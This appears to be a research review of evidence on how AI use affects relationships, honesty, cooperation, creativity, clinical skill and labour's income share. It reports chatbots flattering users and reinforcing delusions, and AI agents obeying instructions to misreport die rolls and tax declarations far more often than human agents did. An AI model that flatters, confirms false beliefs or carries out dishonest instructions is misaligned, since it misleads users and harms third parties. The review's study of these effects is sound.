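Developers train chatbots partly on users' ratings of individual replies. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones. In the experiments with varied tone and real conflicts, they also trusted the AI 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. If a company trains its model to earn high ratings, the model can become more sycophantic without anyone intending it. A company that notices and corrects this may lose users to a competitor that does not.

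Letting users choose their chatbot might not help. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try their three chatbots, unlabeled, and pick one to continue with, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Those people tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Davidson's pessimistic scenario begins with the same preference for flattery.

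The incentive has limits. Nearly half of those 500 people chose a different chatbot, and OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in 2025 after complaints that it flattered users too much. The appeal of warmth may also fade. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, users rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points by the twentieth. A company that judged its models by users' opinions after a month would have less reason to make them warm. But users also became more attached over that month, so a company that counted returning customers might still favour warmth.

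### How to show harm to a relationship

All these findings about relationships are based on what chatbot users said they felt and intended to do. The researchers didn't ask the other person in the relationship, who may notice effects that the user misses. A husband who stops apologising may think his marriage is fine while his wife grows resentful. Another may ask a chatbot to help him calm down before an argument, and his wife may notice the improvement before he does.

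Loneliness scores can miss such changes. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) points out that someone who sees fewer people may not feel lonely at first but may become worse at connecting with others over time. Researchers could test for this social form of deskilling by taking the AI away, as in the learning trials. For example, they could film couples discussing a real disagreement before and after several months of chatbot use. Raters who did not know what each person had used could then score how well each partner listened.

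A stronger trial would recruit pairs of friends or partners and randomly assign one member of each pair to use a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral chatbot or no chatbot. Both people would report separately on how often they talked to each other, whether they had quarrelled, who had apologised and whether the apology had helped. The researchers would need both accounts to interpret a break-up, because the end of a bad relationship may be good for one or both people.

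They would also need to follow the pairs for at least a year, which is difficult. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which linked companion use to less contact with people, surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI, but only 439 answered again about a year later. If the people whose relationships suffered most were the most likely to drop out, the remaining answers would make chatbots look safer than they are.

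Even a trial of pairs would miss the effects of a whole social circle changing its habits. If only one student in a hall of residence confides in a chatbot, the others are still there to talk to, but if most do, a student who would rather talk to a person may find fewer people used to listening. To measure this, researchers would have to assign whole halls to use chatbots or go without, and include the students who never wanted one.

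## Experiments on cooperation, honesty and group judgement

People who want to change an institution usually need help from others, many of whom they have never met. Members of a tenants' association, for example, have to trust the treasurer, turn up when they say they will and agree on what to ask for. AI that acts or speaks for people could make this kind of cooperation harder.

Dependence on AI could erode cooperation partly because delegation dilutes responsibility. A landlord who hides a damp wall from a tenant has to lie in person, but one who tells an AI agent to let the flat quickly may get the same result without deciding to lie. Messages could also stop showing that someone made an effort. A long apology used to mean that the writer had spent time on it, but an AI can write one in seconds. If people consult the same AI system, they may also start to think alike, so five opinions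 would be less independent than they seem.

### Cheating through a machine

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether people are less honest when they delegate. They used a standard task in which people see a die roll and are paid according to the number they report, in this case one US cent per point. Someone who sees a 2 and reports a 6 earns four extra cents by lying. Behaviour in this task predicts some real dishonesty, such as fare-dodging on public transport.

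In the first experiment, researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report ten die rolls themselves or to delegate the reporting to a machine in one of three ways.

| Who or what reported | What people had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Report each roll | 95% |
| A machine following rules | Say which number to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| A machine learning from examples | Choose honest, partly inflated or fully inflated sample reports | about 50% |
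| A machine pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half delegated, and they were roughly as honest as the people in the first experiment who had no choice.

Köbis and colleagues think that people avoid cheating partly because they dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, and that a dial lets them ask for profit without spelling out a lie. People who set rules had to spell out every false report, so this does not explain the drop from 95% to 75%, which the researchers had not expected. Delegating the report may be enough to make lying easier. The dial may also have made people look more dishonest than they were, because only one of its seven settings asked for accuracy alone, and someone who chose a middle setting may not have had a particular lie in mind. But the main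 results held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead.

People usually instruct today's AI systems in words. In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human agent and an AI agent. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, similar to the figure for rules, and there was no clear evidence that people asked the AI to cheat more often than the human. People may therefore be less tempted to cheat when they type instructions in a chat window than when they set a dial, even though they can be just as vague in chat.

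Human and AI agents differed much more in their behaviour than in the instructions they received. When told to cheat as much as possible, human agents obeyed only about 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. AI models obeyed about 95% of the time in the die-roll task and about 60% of the time in a task where people declared their earnings and paid 35% of the declared sum to the Red Cross as a tax.

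Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove this kind of human refusal from government, because a minister who has automated an office no longer needs an official who could decline to falsify a record. Still, refusals with only a few cents at stake are weak evidence about officials, who might obey more often if they could lose their jobs for refusing.

The study tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all well behind current models. Developers can train models to refuse dishonest requests, but the newer models in the study were not safer. GPT-4, the oldest, responded best to added warnings against dishonesty. Across all four, the most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, attached to the user's own instruction. A developer would struggle to write such a ban in advance for every possible way of cheating.

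Customers may not want honest agents either. In another study, people chose an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. A company that sells an honest agent could lose business to a competitor whose agent is less honest, much as a company may lose users by making its chatbot less flattering.

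Köbis and colleagues cite an experiment by Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) in which delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative, rather than more selfish, in a game about a shared risk.

### Playing against someone's chatbot

Economists measure cooperation with games in which people earn money according to what they and a partner choose. The best known is the Prisoner's Dilemma. These are the payoffs in the version that Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, used:

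| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get 5, partner gets 5 | You get 1, partner gets 8 |
| You defect | You get 8, partner gets 1 | You get 3, partner gets 3 |

You earn more by defecting whether your partner cooperates (8 instead of 5) or defects (3 instead of 1). But if you both defect, you get 3 each, when you could have had 5 each by cooperating. The share of people who cooperate therefore shows how many will give up some money for a better joint result.

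Dvorak and colleagues used four other games. In the Trust Game, one player can send 2 units to another, the experimenters triple the sum, and the receiver decides how much to return. In the Ultimatum Game, one player offers a split of 10 units, and both get nothing if the other rejects it. In the Stag Hunt, players earn the most by cooperating, but only if both do. In the Coordination Game, players each pick a planet from a list of five without communicating, and earn more if their choices match.

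The main experiment had 2,905 participants. In some conditions, they said what they would do if their partner made the decision and what they would do if ChatGPT made it for the partner. The partner received the winnings either way, so anyone who treated ChatGPT badly was taking money from a person.

| Behaviour | Towards a person | Towards ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Sent money in the Trust Game | 74% | 62% |
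| Cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the Stag Hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Chose the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
| Average offer in the Ultimatum Game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |

People were less cooperative towards ChatGPT in every game. The differences were moderate, and the design may have enlarged them, because asking people for both answers together invites them to treat the two cases differently. Letting people adjust ChatGPT to their own personality did not help.

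ChatGPT always cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which raised the players' total earnings but left the person it represented with less. At the rates in the table, two people playing each other would earn about 4.4 units each on average. If ChatGPT played for one of them, that person would get only about 3.0, while the opponent would earn about 6.5. Anyone who learned this would want a less cooperative agent, and if everybody switched to one, the gain in total earnings would disappear.

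ChatGPT did badly in the Coordination Game because it rarely chose the planet that most people chose. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, also found that language models did well in games that reward self-interest and poorly in games that require coordination.

When people did not know whether ChatGPT or their partner was deciding, they behaved as they would towards a person. They also delegated slightly more often when they could hide it (41% of decisions, compared with 38%). Disclosure protected people from being misled but made them less cooperative. The study used an early version of ChatGPT, and participants got no feedback between games. With experience, they might have learned to trust it or to exploit it.

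### Suspected and actual use of suggested replies

An earlier study, *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023), found a similar conflict in ordinary conversation. The researchers asked 219 pairs of strangers to discuss a policy issue by text for about seven minutes, and randomly chose who could see Google's "smart replies", short suggested answers that a user can send with one tap. People with access sent about 10% more messages per minute.

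People felt closer to partners who used more smart replies and rated them as more cooperative. The suggestions tend to be cheerful, and partners who received them wrote more positive messages in return. But people who suspected their partner of using more smart replies rated that partner as less cooperative, whether or not they were right. Suspected use correlated only weakly with actual use (0.22).

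The result for actual use is stronger evidence because the researchers randomly assigned access to AI, but not suspicion that a partner was using it. Someone who disliked a partner's curt replies might have decided afterwards that a machine had written them. Kleinert et al. (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, varied what people believed about their partners. AI partners built more closeness than human ones only when the researchers labelled the AI as human.

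According to the review *Human 2.0?*, people seem to object less to AI itself than to the idea of someone outsourcing a personal effort. If so, AI could harm people who never use it. Someone who spends an evening writing an apology may get no credit if the reader assumes a chatbot wrote it. These experiments were too short to show whether such suspicion spreads through a workplace or neighbourhood.

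### An AI mediator for political disagreements

AI can also help people cooperate. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works with small groups, usually of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
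2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system combines these predictions as if counting votes.
4. People rank the leading drafts themselves and criticise the winner.
5. The system writes revised statements, and people vote again.

The simulated vote in the third step contributed most to the system's success, according to Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*

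In one experiment, 75 groups compared the AI system's statements with statements by a group member whom the researchers had trained and offered a bonus for winning. People preferred the system's statement 56% of the time. This is a modest advantage over amateurs and gives little evidence of how the system would compare with a professional mediator.

The researchers also asked people for their positions before and after the process. They scored agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the unanimous share rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement did not rise in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. Those members never talked to each other, so the experiment does not show that the AI works better than ordinary discussion. Views also converged when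 a human mediator's statement won, which suggests that mediation helps whether a person or an AI does it. The AI's advantage is that it takes seconds and could serve far more groups.

The system gave minority opinions a weight of about 36% in the revised statements, although minorities made up 29% of group members on average. People's own views still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

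The system does not check facts, so a misinformed group can agree on something false. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, which is to let people reason freely together. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that certain groups can be much less willing to accept AI mediation, so some people may refuse to take part.

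Another trial avoided the first problem by not seeking agreement. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive political chat an AI assistant that suggested rewordings, which the person could accept, change or ignore. The other person reported a better conversation, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, though neither changed their position on the policy.

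### Do people's ideas become more alike?

A group gains from deliberation only if its members bring different ideas to it. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024), Doshi and Hauser had 293 people write very short stories, some with access to story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated stories by people who could request up to five ideas as 8% more novel and 9% more useful (closer to publishable) than stories by people without access. But stories by people with access to AI ideas were more similar to one another. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma like the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each writer gains from using AI while readers get less variety.

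How people and AI divide the work affects how much variety is lost. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) had 285 students write one story alone and, the next day, another with ChatGPT 3.5 under one of three arrangements. They measured how close each story's meaning was to the average of the others, on a scale where 1 means identical.

| Who did the work | Average similarity |
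|---|---|
| The student alone | 0.647 |
| The student planned, ChatGPT drafted and edited | 0.710 |
| Both worked together throughout | 0.743 |
| ChatGPT did everything, the student approved or rejected | 0.779 |

The three arrangements took about the same time, so students who did their own planning were no slower. The comparison with unaided writing is less reliable than the others because all the students worked alone first.

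*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) reports a similar pattern with metaphors. Metaphors became more alike when AI suggested them. When people thought of their own metaphors and AI only helped to explain them, the metaphors stayed about as varied as unaided ones, but the explanations became more alike in style. Dong and Yakura also asked AI models to imitate the participants, using details such as age, education and first language. Even the most varied set of imitations had only about 75% of the diversity of the unaided human metaphors. A council that consulted simulated residents might therefore miss some of what real residents would say.

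Some evidence suggests that people's ideas remain more alike after they stop using AI. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, had 61 students do creative tasks for a week, about half of them with ChatGPT on the middle five days. The ChatGPT users' advantage in creativity largely vanished once they worked without it. A month later, their ideas were still more alike than the other group's, with an average similarity of 0.39 compared with 0.33. The study was small and the follow-up used a single task, listing uses for a sponge, so the lasting effect needs a larger test.

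The mechanism that makes stories similar could also make people's mistakes similar, and so affect a group's judgement. Suppose that five committee members each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time and that their mistakes are unrelated. A majority vote will be right about 84% of the time. If all five instead adopt the answer of one chatbot that is right 80% of the time, each member becomes more accurate, but the committee's accuracy falls to 80%. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) links such shared errors to research on "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same model. A chatbot that was right 95% of the time would improve the committee's answers. On questions with no correct answer, such as what a town should build on an empty site, greater accuracy cannot make up for the loss of members' own opinions.

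### Which kinds of delegation do harm

Keeping the final say does not seem to protect people much. The students who approved or rejected ChatGPT's work produced the most similar stories, and the people who set the dial had full control over it. How much people contribute before the machine starts seems to matter more. People who gave only a goal cheated most, while those who wrote out rules mostly stayed honest. Users of the Habermas Machine wrote their opinions before seeing any draft, and the metaphors stayed varied when people thought of their own.

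Harm is also more likely when nobody in the chain can refuse a dishonest instruction. A human agent who won't cheat protects others, but an AI agent can do so only if its developer has trained it to refuse and customers still choose it. The evidence on disclosing AI use is less clear. People cooperate less when they know AI is involved, but if they aren't told, they have to guess and are often wrong.

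Individuals have little reason to choose the arrangements that are best for the group. The tenants' association could ask members to write down their own views before consulting a chatbot, but a member who ignored the request might well submit a more impressive proposal than those who followed it.

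## Observations of doctors, workers and chatbot users

Hospital records, chat logs and surveys show how people fare when they use AI at work and at home, sometimes over months or years. But they lack the random assignment that made the experiments good evidence of cause.

### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence that experienced professionals do worse after working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor looks for and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of the doctor's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

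*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) uses records from four Polish centres to compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it, in late 2021, and in the three months after. The AI system marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. As part of a larger trial, it switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the system.

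| Period | Procedures | Adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, on days without it | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, on days with it | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5), a relative decline of about 21%. At their old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients, rather than 145.

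All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. That would be complacency more than deskilling in the strict sense. The doctors still did nearly half of the later procedures without AI, so they had plenty of practice, and they seem unlikely to have forgotten in three months what they had been doing for decades. That also casts doubt on the forgetting rate that Park and colleagues took from this study.

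### What else changed in those months

Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the later period. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more rushed, although their total workload probably rose by less because they no longer did screening examinations.

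The extra patients may also have had fewer adenomas. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for sex, whether patients were over 60, and alarm symptoms such as bleeding. But they did not know why 37% of the patients had been referred, so they could not fully adjust for changes in the mix of patients.

The results on days with AI give another reason for doubt. In randomised trials, AI has raised detection rates by about 8 percentage points on average, yet the Polish doctors found adenomas less often with AI than they had without it a few months earlier. A change in patients would easily explain this, because it would lower the rate both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues instead suspect that AI makes doctors worse when they work without it, so that trials comparing the two conditions exaggerate AI's benefit. The drop from the earlier unaided rate to the later rate with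 AI could also be due to chance.

The decline was very uneven. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, fell furthest. Part of this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

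The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per procedure as before, and cancer in eight later patients compared with six earlier ones. The results show no sign that they missed the most dangerous growths, but such growths are too rare for a study of this size to rule that out.

In a reply with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue, without offering data, that doctors may have moved their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall, and that this need not be harmful. The Polish researchers told their critics that the study was meant to generate hypotheses rather than settle the matter. One of them, Yuichi Mori, told Lenharo that more studies were needed to confirm the effect.

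### Studies that found no decline

Mori then worked on a Norwegian study that tested the same idea differently, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was gone. The researchers counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that needs no laboratory test.

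| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced (over 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it but made no clear difference to the experienced ones. After adjusting for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after having AI than before. Among the experienced doctors, three improved and three declined.

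This result contradicts the Polish one less than it seems to. The margin of error for the experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish decline. The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss might appear while doctors are using AI and fade after they stop, as one would expect if the problem were attention rather than forgotten skill. Their study also counted only larger polyps, so it could have missed a decline in finding small ones.

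The Norwegian trainees' results are harder to interpret because the trainees were gaining experience throughout. On average, the phase after AI came about two years after their first procedure in the study, so ordinary learning could have hidden some harm from AI. Three of the seven also did no more than 25 colonoscopies in that last phase.

A longer study in Japan also found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared rooms with and without AI at one centre for three years. The study covered 53 endoscopists, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Unaided detection held steady, and the doctors who had been best at finding adenomas before AI arrived seemed to improve further, though doctors can get better over three years for many reasons.

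Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that doctors in the Japanese data had found more invasive cancers without AI than with it. They suggest that the system distracts doctors with trivial growths. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) gives the counts as 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, in groups of equal size. Okumura's team points out that these cancers averaged two centimetres across, so doctors would hardly need AI to see them, and suspects that the two groups of patients differed in some unrecorded way. If Henry and East are right, a hospital's detection rate could rise while its doctors became worse at finding invasive cancers, the most important part of the job.

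Doctors who learn with AI from the start may not be worse off. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that endoscopists trained with AI went on to score better on quality measures than those trained without it, but the study included only six people.

These studies make it plausible that people's unaided performance drops temporarily while they use AI regularly. They provide little support for the idea that a few months of use causes a lasting loss of skill. Nobody has yet tested experienced endoscopists who worked with AI every day for five years and then had to do without it.

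### A week of conversations with Claude

Colonoscopy records cover a single task with a measurable result, but most people use chatbots for many purposes, and nobody measures the results. *Who's in Charge?* is the largest search so far for harm in such use. Researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025.

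The researchers looked for situational disempowerment, which means distorted beliefs, distorted value judgements, or actions that go against a person's values. Transcripts rarely show a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for such harm. They rated each conversation on three scales as none, mild, moderate or severe. The last column gives Anthropic's rates of severe cases.

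| Potential for | Example of a severe case | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | A user trusts only Claude to judge right and wrong | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | A user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases of each kind were far more common, appearing in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. But the "mild" category includes cases that few people would call a loss of power, such as a user asking whether to send a message now or Claude failing to correct a minor factual error.

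About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of harm, compared with under 1% of conversations about software, which made up about 40% of all use. In one group of conversations, Claude wrote users' romantic messages word for word at their request and gave instructions such as how many hours to wait before sending the next one.

The false beliefs usually began with the user, who arrived with a suspicion, asked Claude whether it was right, and built on it each time Claude agreed. The user might well have believed it anyway. Someone who already thinks the neighbours are spying on them has a reason to ask a chatbot about it, so these conversations show only that Claude reinforced such beliefs.

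The researchers also had to use AI to rate the conversations, because they were private and there were too many for people to read. One Claude model screened out harmless conversations and another rated the rest. More than 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose test on a four-level scale. Small errors matter more when a problem is rare. If the system wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two thirds of the severe cases of distorted belief. The screening step also missed about a tenth of the conversations with a moderate or severe problem.

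The study does not measure deskilling. Its definition of disempowerment excludes a person who loses the ability to navigate by the stars but has GPS. It also does not measure people's influence over institutions, because each transcript shows only one person and one chatbot.

### From conversations to people

*Who's in Charge?* gives the example of a service with 100 million conversations a day, where a rate of 1 in 1,300 would mean about 76,000 severe cases of potential distorted belief every day. The example assumes that other services resemble Claude, but their rates could be higher or lower. A service whose users talk less about software and more about their relationships would probably have a higher rate.

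Some of those 76,000 conversations would come from the same people. If the risk were the same in every conversation, someone who had three a day would have a severe one about every 14 months, and most regular users would be affected eventually. If a few distressed people accounted for nearly all the severe conversations, most users would never have one. The researchers did not link conversations by the same person, so they cannot tell which is closer to the truth. The right response depends on the answer, because a few people in crisis need a different kind of help from a population whose judgement is slowly shifting.

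Moderate or severe potential for harm was more common among vulnerable users and among those who were strongly attached to Claude or depended on it. About 1 in 300 conversations came from users who seemed severely vulnerable, for example because they were in acute distress. Heavy reliance could make people worse off, but people who are already struggling also have more reason to rely on a chatbot.

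Some transcripts contain evidence of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for instance by confronting a supposed conspirator. In another 0.018%, users regretted something they had done on Claude's advice. Some sent a message Claude had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me".

*Who's in Charge?* treats these figures as a lower bound, because people who regret a message may not tell the chatbot about it. For example, a woman might talk to Claude at length about ending her marriage and never mention it again. The transcript would be the same whether she left and was relieved, left and was miserable, or changed her mind and stayed, so someone would have to ask her to find out which happened.

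Users tended to like the conversations that worried the researchers. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for harm had a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but much lower than average when they regretted an action. Unlike users who regret an action, those who adopt a false belief don't notice that anything went wrong, so they feel informed.

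These ratings fit the experiments in which people preferred flattering chatbots, but they are weaker evidence, because few users rate answers and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious one. The researchers also tested a system that Anthropic uses to predict which answers people will prefer, and found that it neither clearly encouraged nor discouraged disempowering replies. Training with this system would therefore not necessarily reinforce such replies just because users like them, but it would do little to reduce them.

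Among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. It rose even within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot fully explain the increase. New Claude models came out shortly before the sharp rise, but users may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or those who confide in it may have become more likely to rate their conversations.

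### What doctors and nurses fear

In June 2026, Lenharo reported that 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing their skills through over-reliance on AI. The figures come from Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026). But the published question, "How concerned are you about deskilling?", did not specify whose skills were at risk, so a senior surgeon who worried only about trainees could honestly have answered "very".

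How worried doctors say they are about losing skills depends heavily on whose skills the question is about. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 70% of the 1,163 respondents were somewhat or very concerned that medical students and junior doctors would lose skills, 40% were concerned about their colleagues, and 28% about themselves. The most quoted figure therefore probably reflects worry about the profession much more than doctors' fears for their own abilities.

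The doctors may be right that trainees face the greater risk, because trainees may never develop the skills at all (never-skilling). More doctors worried about their colleagues than about themselves, which is harder to explain because the doctors are one another's colleagues. Some may be overconfident. Among physicians with less than ten years in practice, 35% worried about their own skills, compared with 21% of those with more than thirty years.

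The Wolters Kluwer survey was also much smaller. The company says the polling firm Ipsos questioned 203 doctors and 152 nurses from online panels over four days in March 2026. With samples this small, the gap between the two professions could easily be due to chance. Wolters Kluwer sells medical reference tools, so it has a commercial interest in what clinicians think of rival AI products.

Neither survey tested anyone's skill, and news coverage of the Polish study may have caused some of the fear. A lack of fear is no better as evidence, since the Turkish students and the Finnish accountants had not noticed the effect on their own abilities.

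The surveys are more useful as a record of how fast practice is changing. In Wolters Kluwer's surveys, the share of doctors who used AI several times a day at work rose from 10% in 2025 to 38% in 2026. In the American Medical Association's survey, 39% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, but only 17% used it to help with diagnosis. If American doctors are losing skills, the decline may show up first in how well they read research and write notes, which nobody measures as carefully as adenoma detection.

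### Less effort or less ability?

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 office workers who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The participants described 936 tasks they had done with it and reported, for each task, whether they had thought critically and whether AI had made the thinking easier or harder.

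For every kind of thinking in the survey, from recalling facts to evaluating an argument, people reported less effort with AI in most cases. Those with more confidence in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. People also said their work had shifted from gathering information to checking it, and from writing to fitting the AI's answers into a document.

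Lee and colleagues surveyed people only once, so they could not tell whether trusting AI led people to think less, thinking less led them to trust AI, or something else caused both. People may trust AI most with routine tasks, such as rewording an email, which need little critical thought anyway. Someone who dislikes checking details may also find it convenient to believe that the AI is reliable.

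People can put less effort into a task without losing the ability to do it, so only a test without AI would show whether their ability has declined. Lee and colleagues ran no such test, and they acknowledge that some participants confused an easier task with less critical thinking. Most of the frequent users in the Gallup survey noticed no change in mental effort, but the question was about work in general, so they may have saved effort on the tasks they gave to AI and spent it elsewhere.

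### Teenagers with AI companions

Common Sense Media, an American organisation that advises families on media, surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025 for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*. Of these, 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. About a third had used one for social interaction or relationships, and a similar share had discussed something serious with an AI companion instead of a person.

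The headline figure needs some care because the survey counted general chatbots such as ChatGPT if teenagers used them as companions, and many respondents were just curious or wanted entertainment. Eighty per cent of users spent more time with real friends than with AI companions, though about a third found conversations with the companions at least as satisfying as those with friends. The survey does not show that companion use affects friendships, but it does show that such use was already common by 2025, so even a small effect would be worth looking for.

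A later survey could find that teenagers who used companions were lonelier than those who did not, even if the companions had no effect. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 teenagers are lonely, and that half of the lonely ones use a companion but only a fifth of the other 800 do. Of the 260 users, 100 (38%) would be lonely, compared with 100 (14%) of the 740 non-users. Users would be nearly three times as likely to be lonely, entirely because lonely teenagers were more likely to become users. This is called reverse causation, in which the supposed effect is really the cause.

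Researchers can reduce this problem by surveying the same people more than once and comparing those who were equally lonely at the start. Folk and Dunn's survey, which followed people over time, found evidence for both directions. This would be worrying if each made the other worse, but a third factor, such as moving to a new school, could still drive both. The randomised trials of companionship avoid this problem but lasted only weeks.

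The Norwegian study comes closest to the evidence needed on skills, because it measured what the same doctors could do before, during and after their time with AI instead of asking how they felt about it. But it lacked a comparison group of similar doctors who never had AI. Hospitals and offices that introduce a system in stages could use the teams that get it last as a comparison group at little cost. They would have to measure everyone's unaided work before the first team starts, when nobody yet has a reason to expect a loss of skill.

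## Society-wide records of work, shared knowledge and government

If institutions are starting to need people less, national records should eventually show workers receiving a smaller share of income, people adding less to public stores of knowledge, and officials making fewer decisions themselves. Some records already show such changes, but each change has possible causes other than AI.

### Labour's share of income

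The labour share is the part of economic output that workers receive as wages and benefits. The rest goes to the owners of capital, mostly as profits, rent and interest. In US businesses outside farming, the labour share was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*.

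Most of the ten-point fall in the labor share came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), by researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, puts the share at around 63% for much of the late twentieth century. The share began to fall in the early 2000s and dropped sharply in the financial crisis. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows it mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010.

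Kulveit and colleagues propose the labour share as one measure of disempowerment. They wrote in 2025 that it had stayed near 60% for over a century, but they used a different dataset from the official US series, which has been much less steady. Because the official series fell so far without generative AI, a further fall would be weak evidence that AI is responsible.

The fall in labour's share of US income has been particularly steep over the past year, according to Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, whose remarks are reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). But the economist Gregory Daco attributes the productivity gains behind the fall to a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and investment, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*. The labour share falls whenever productivity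 grows faster than pay after inflation. In the second quarter of 2026, output grew 1.7% while hours worked grew only 0.3%, and pay barely kept up with prices.

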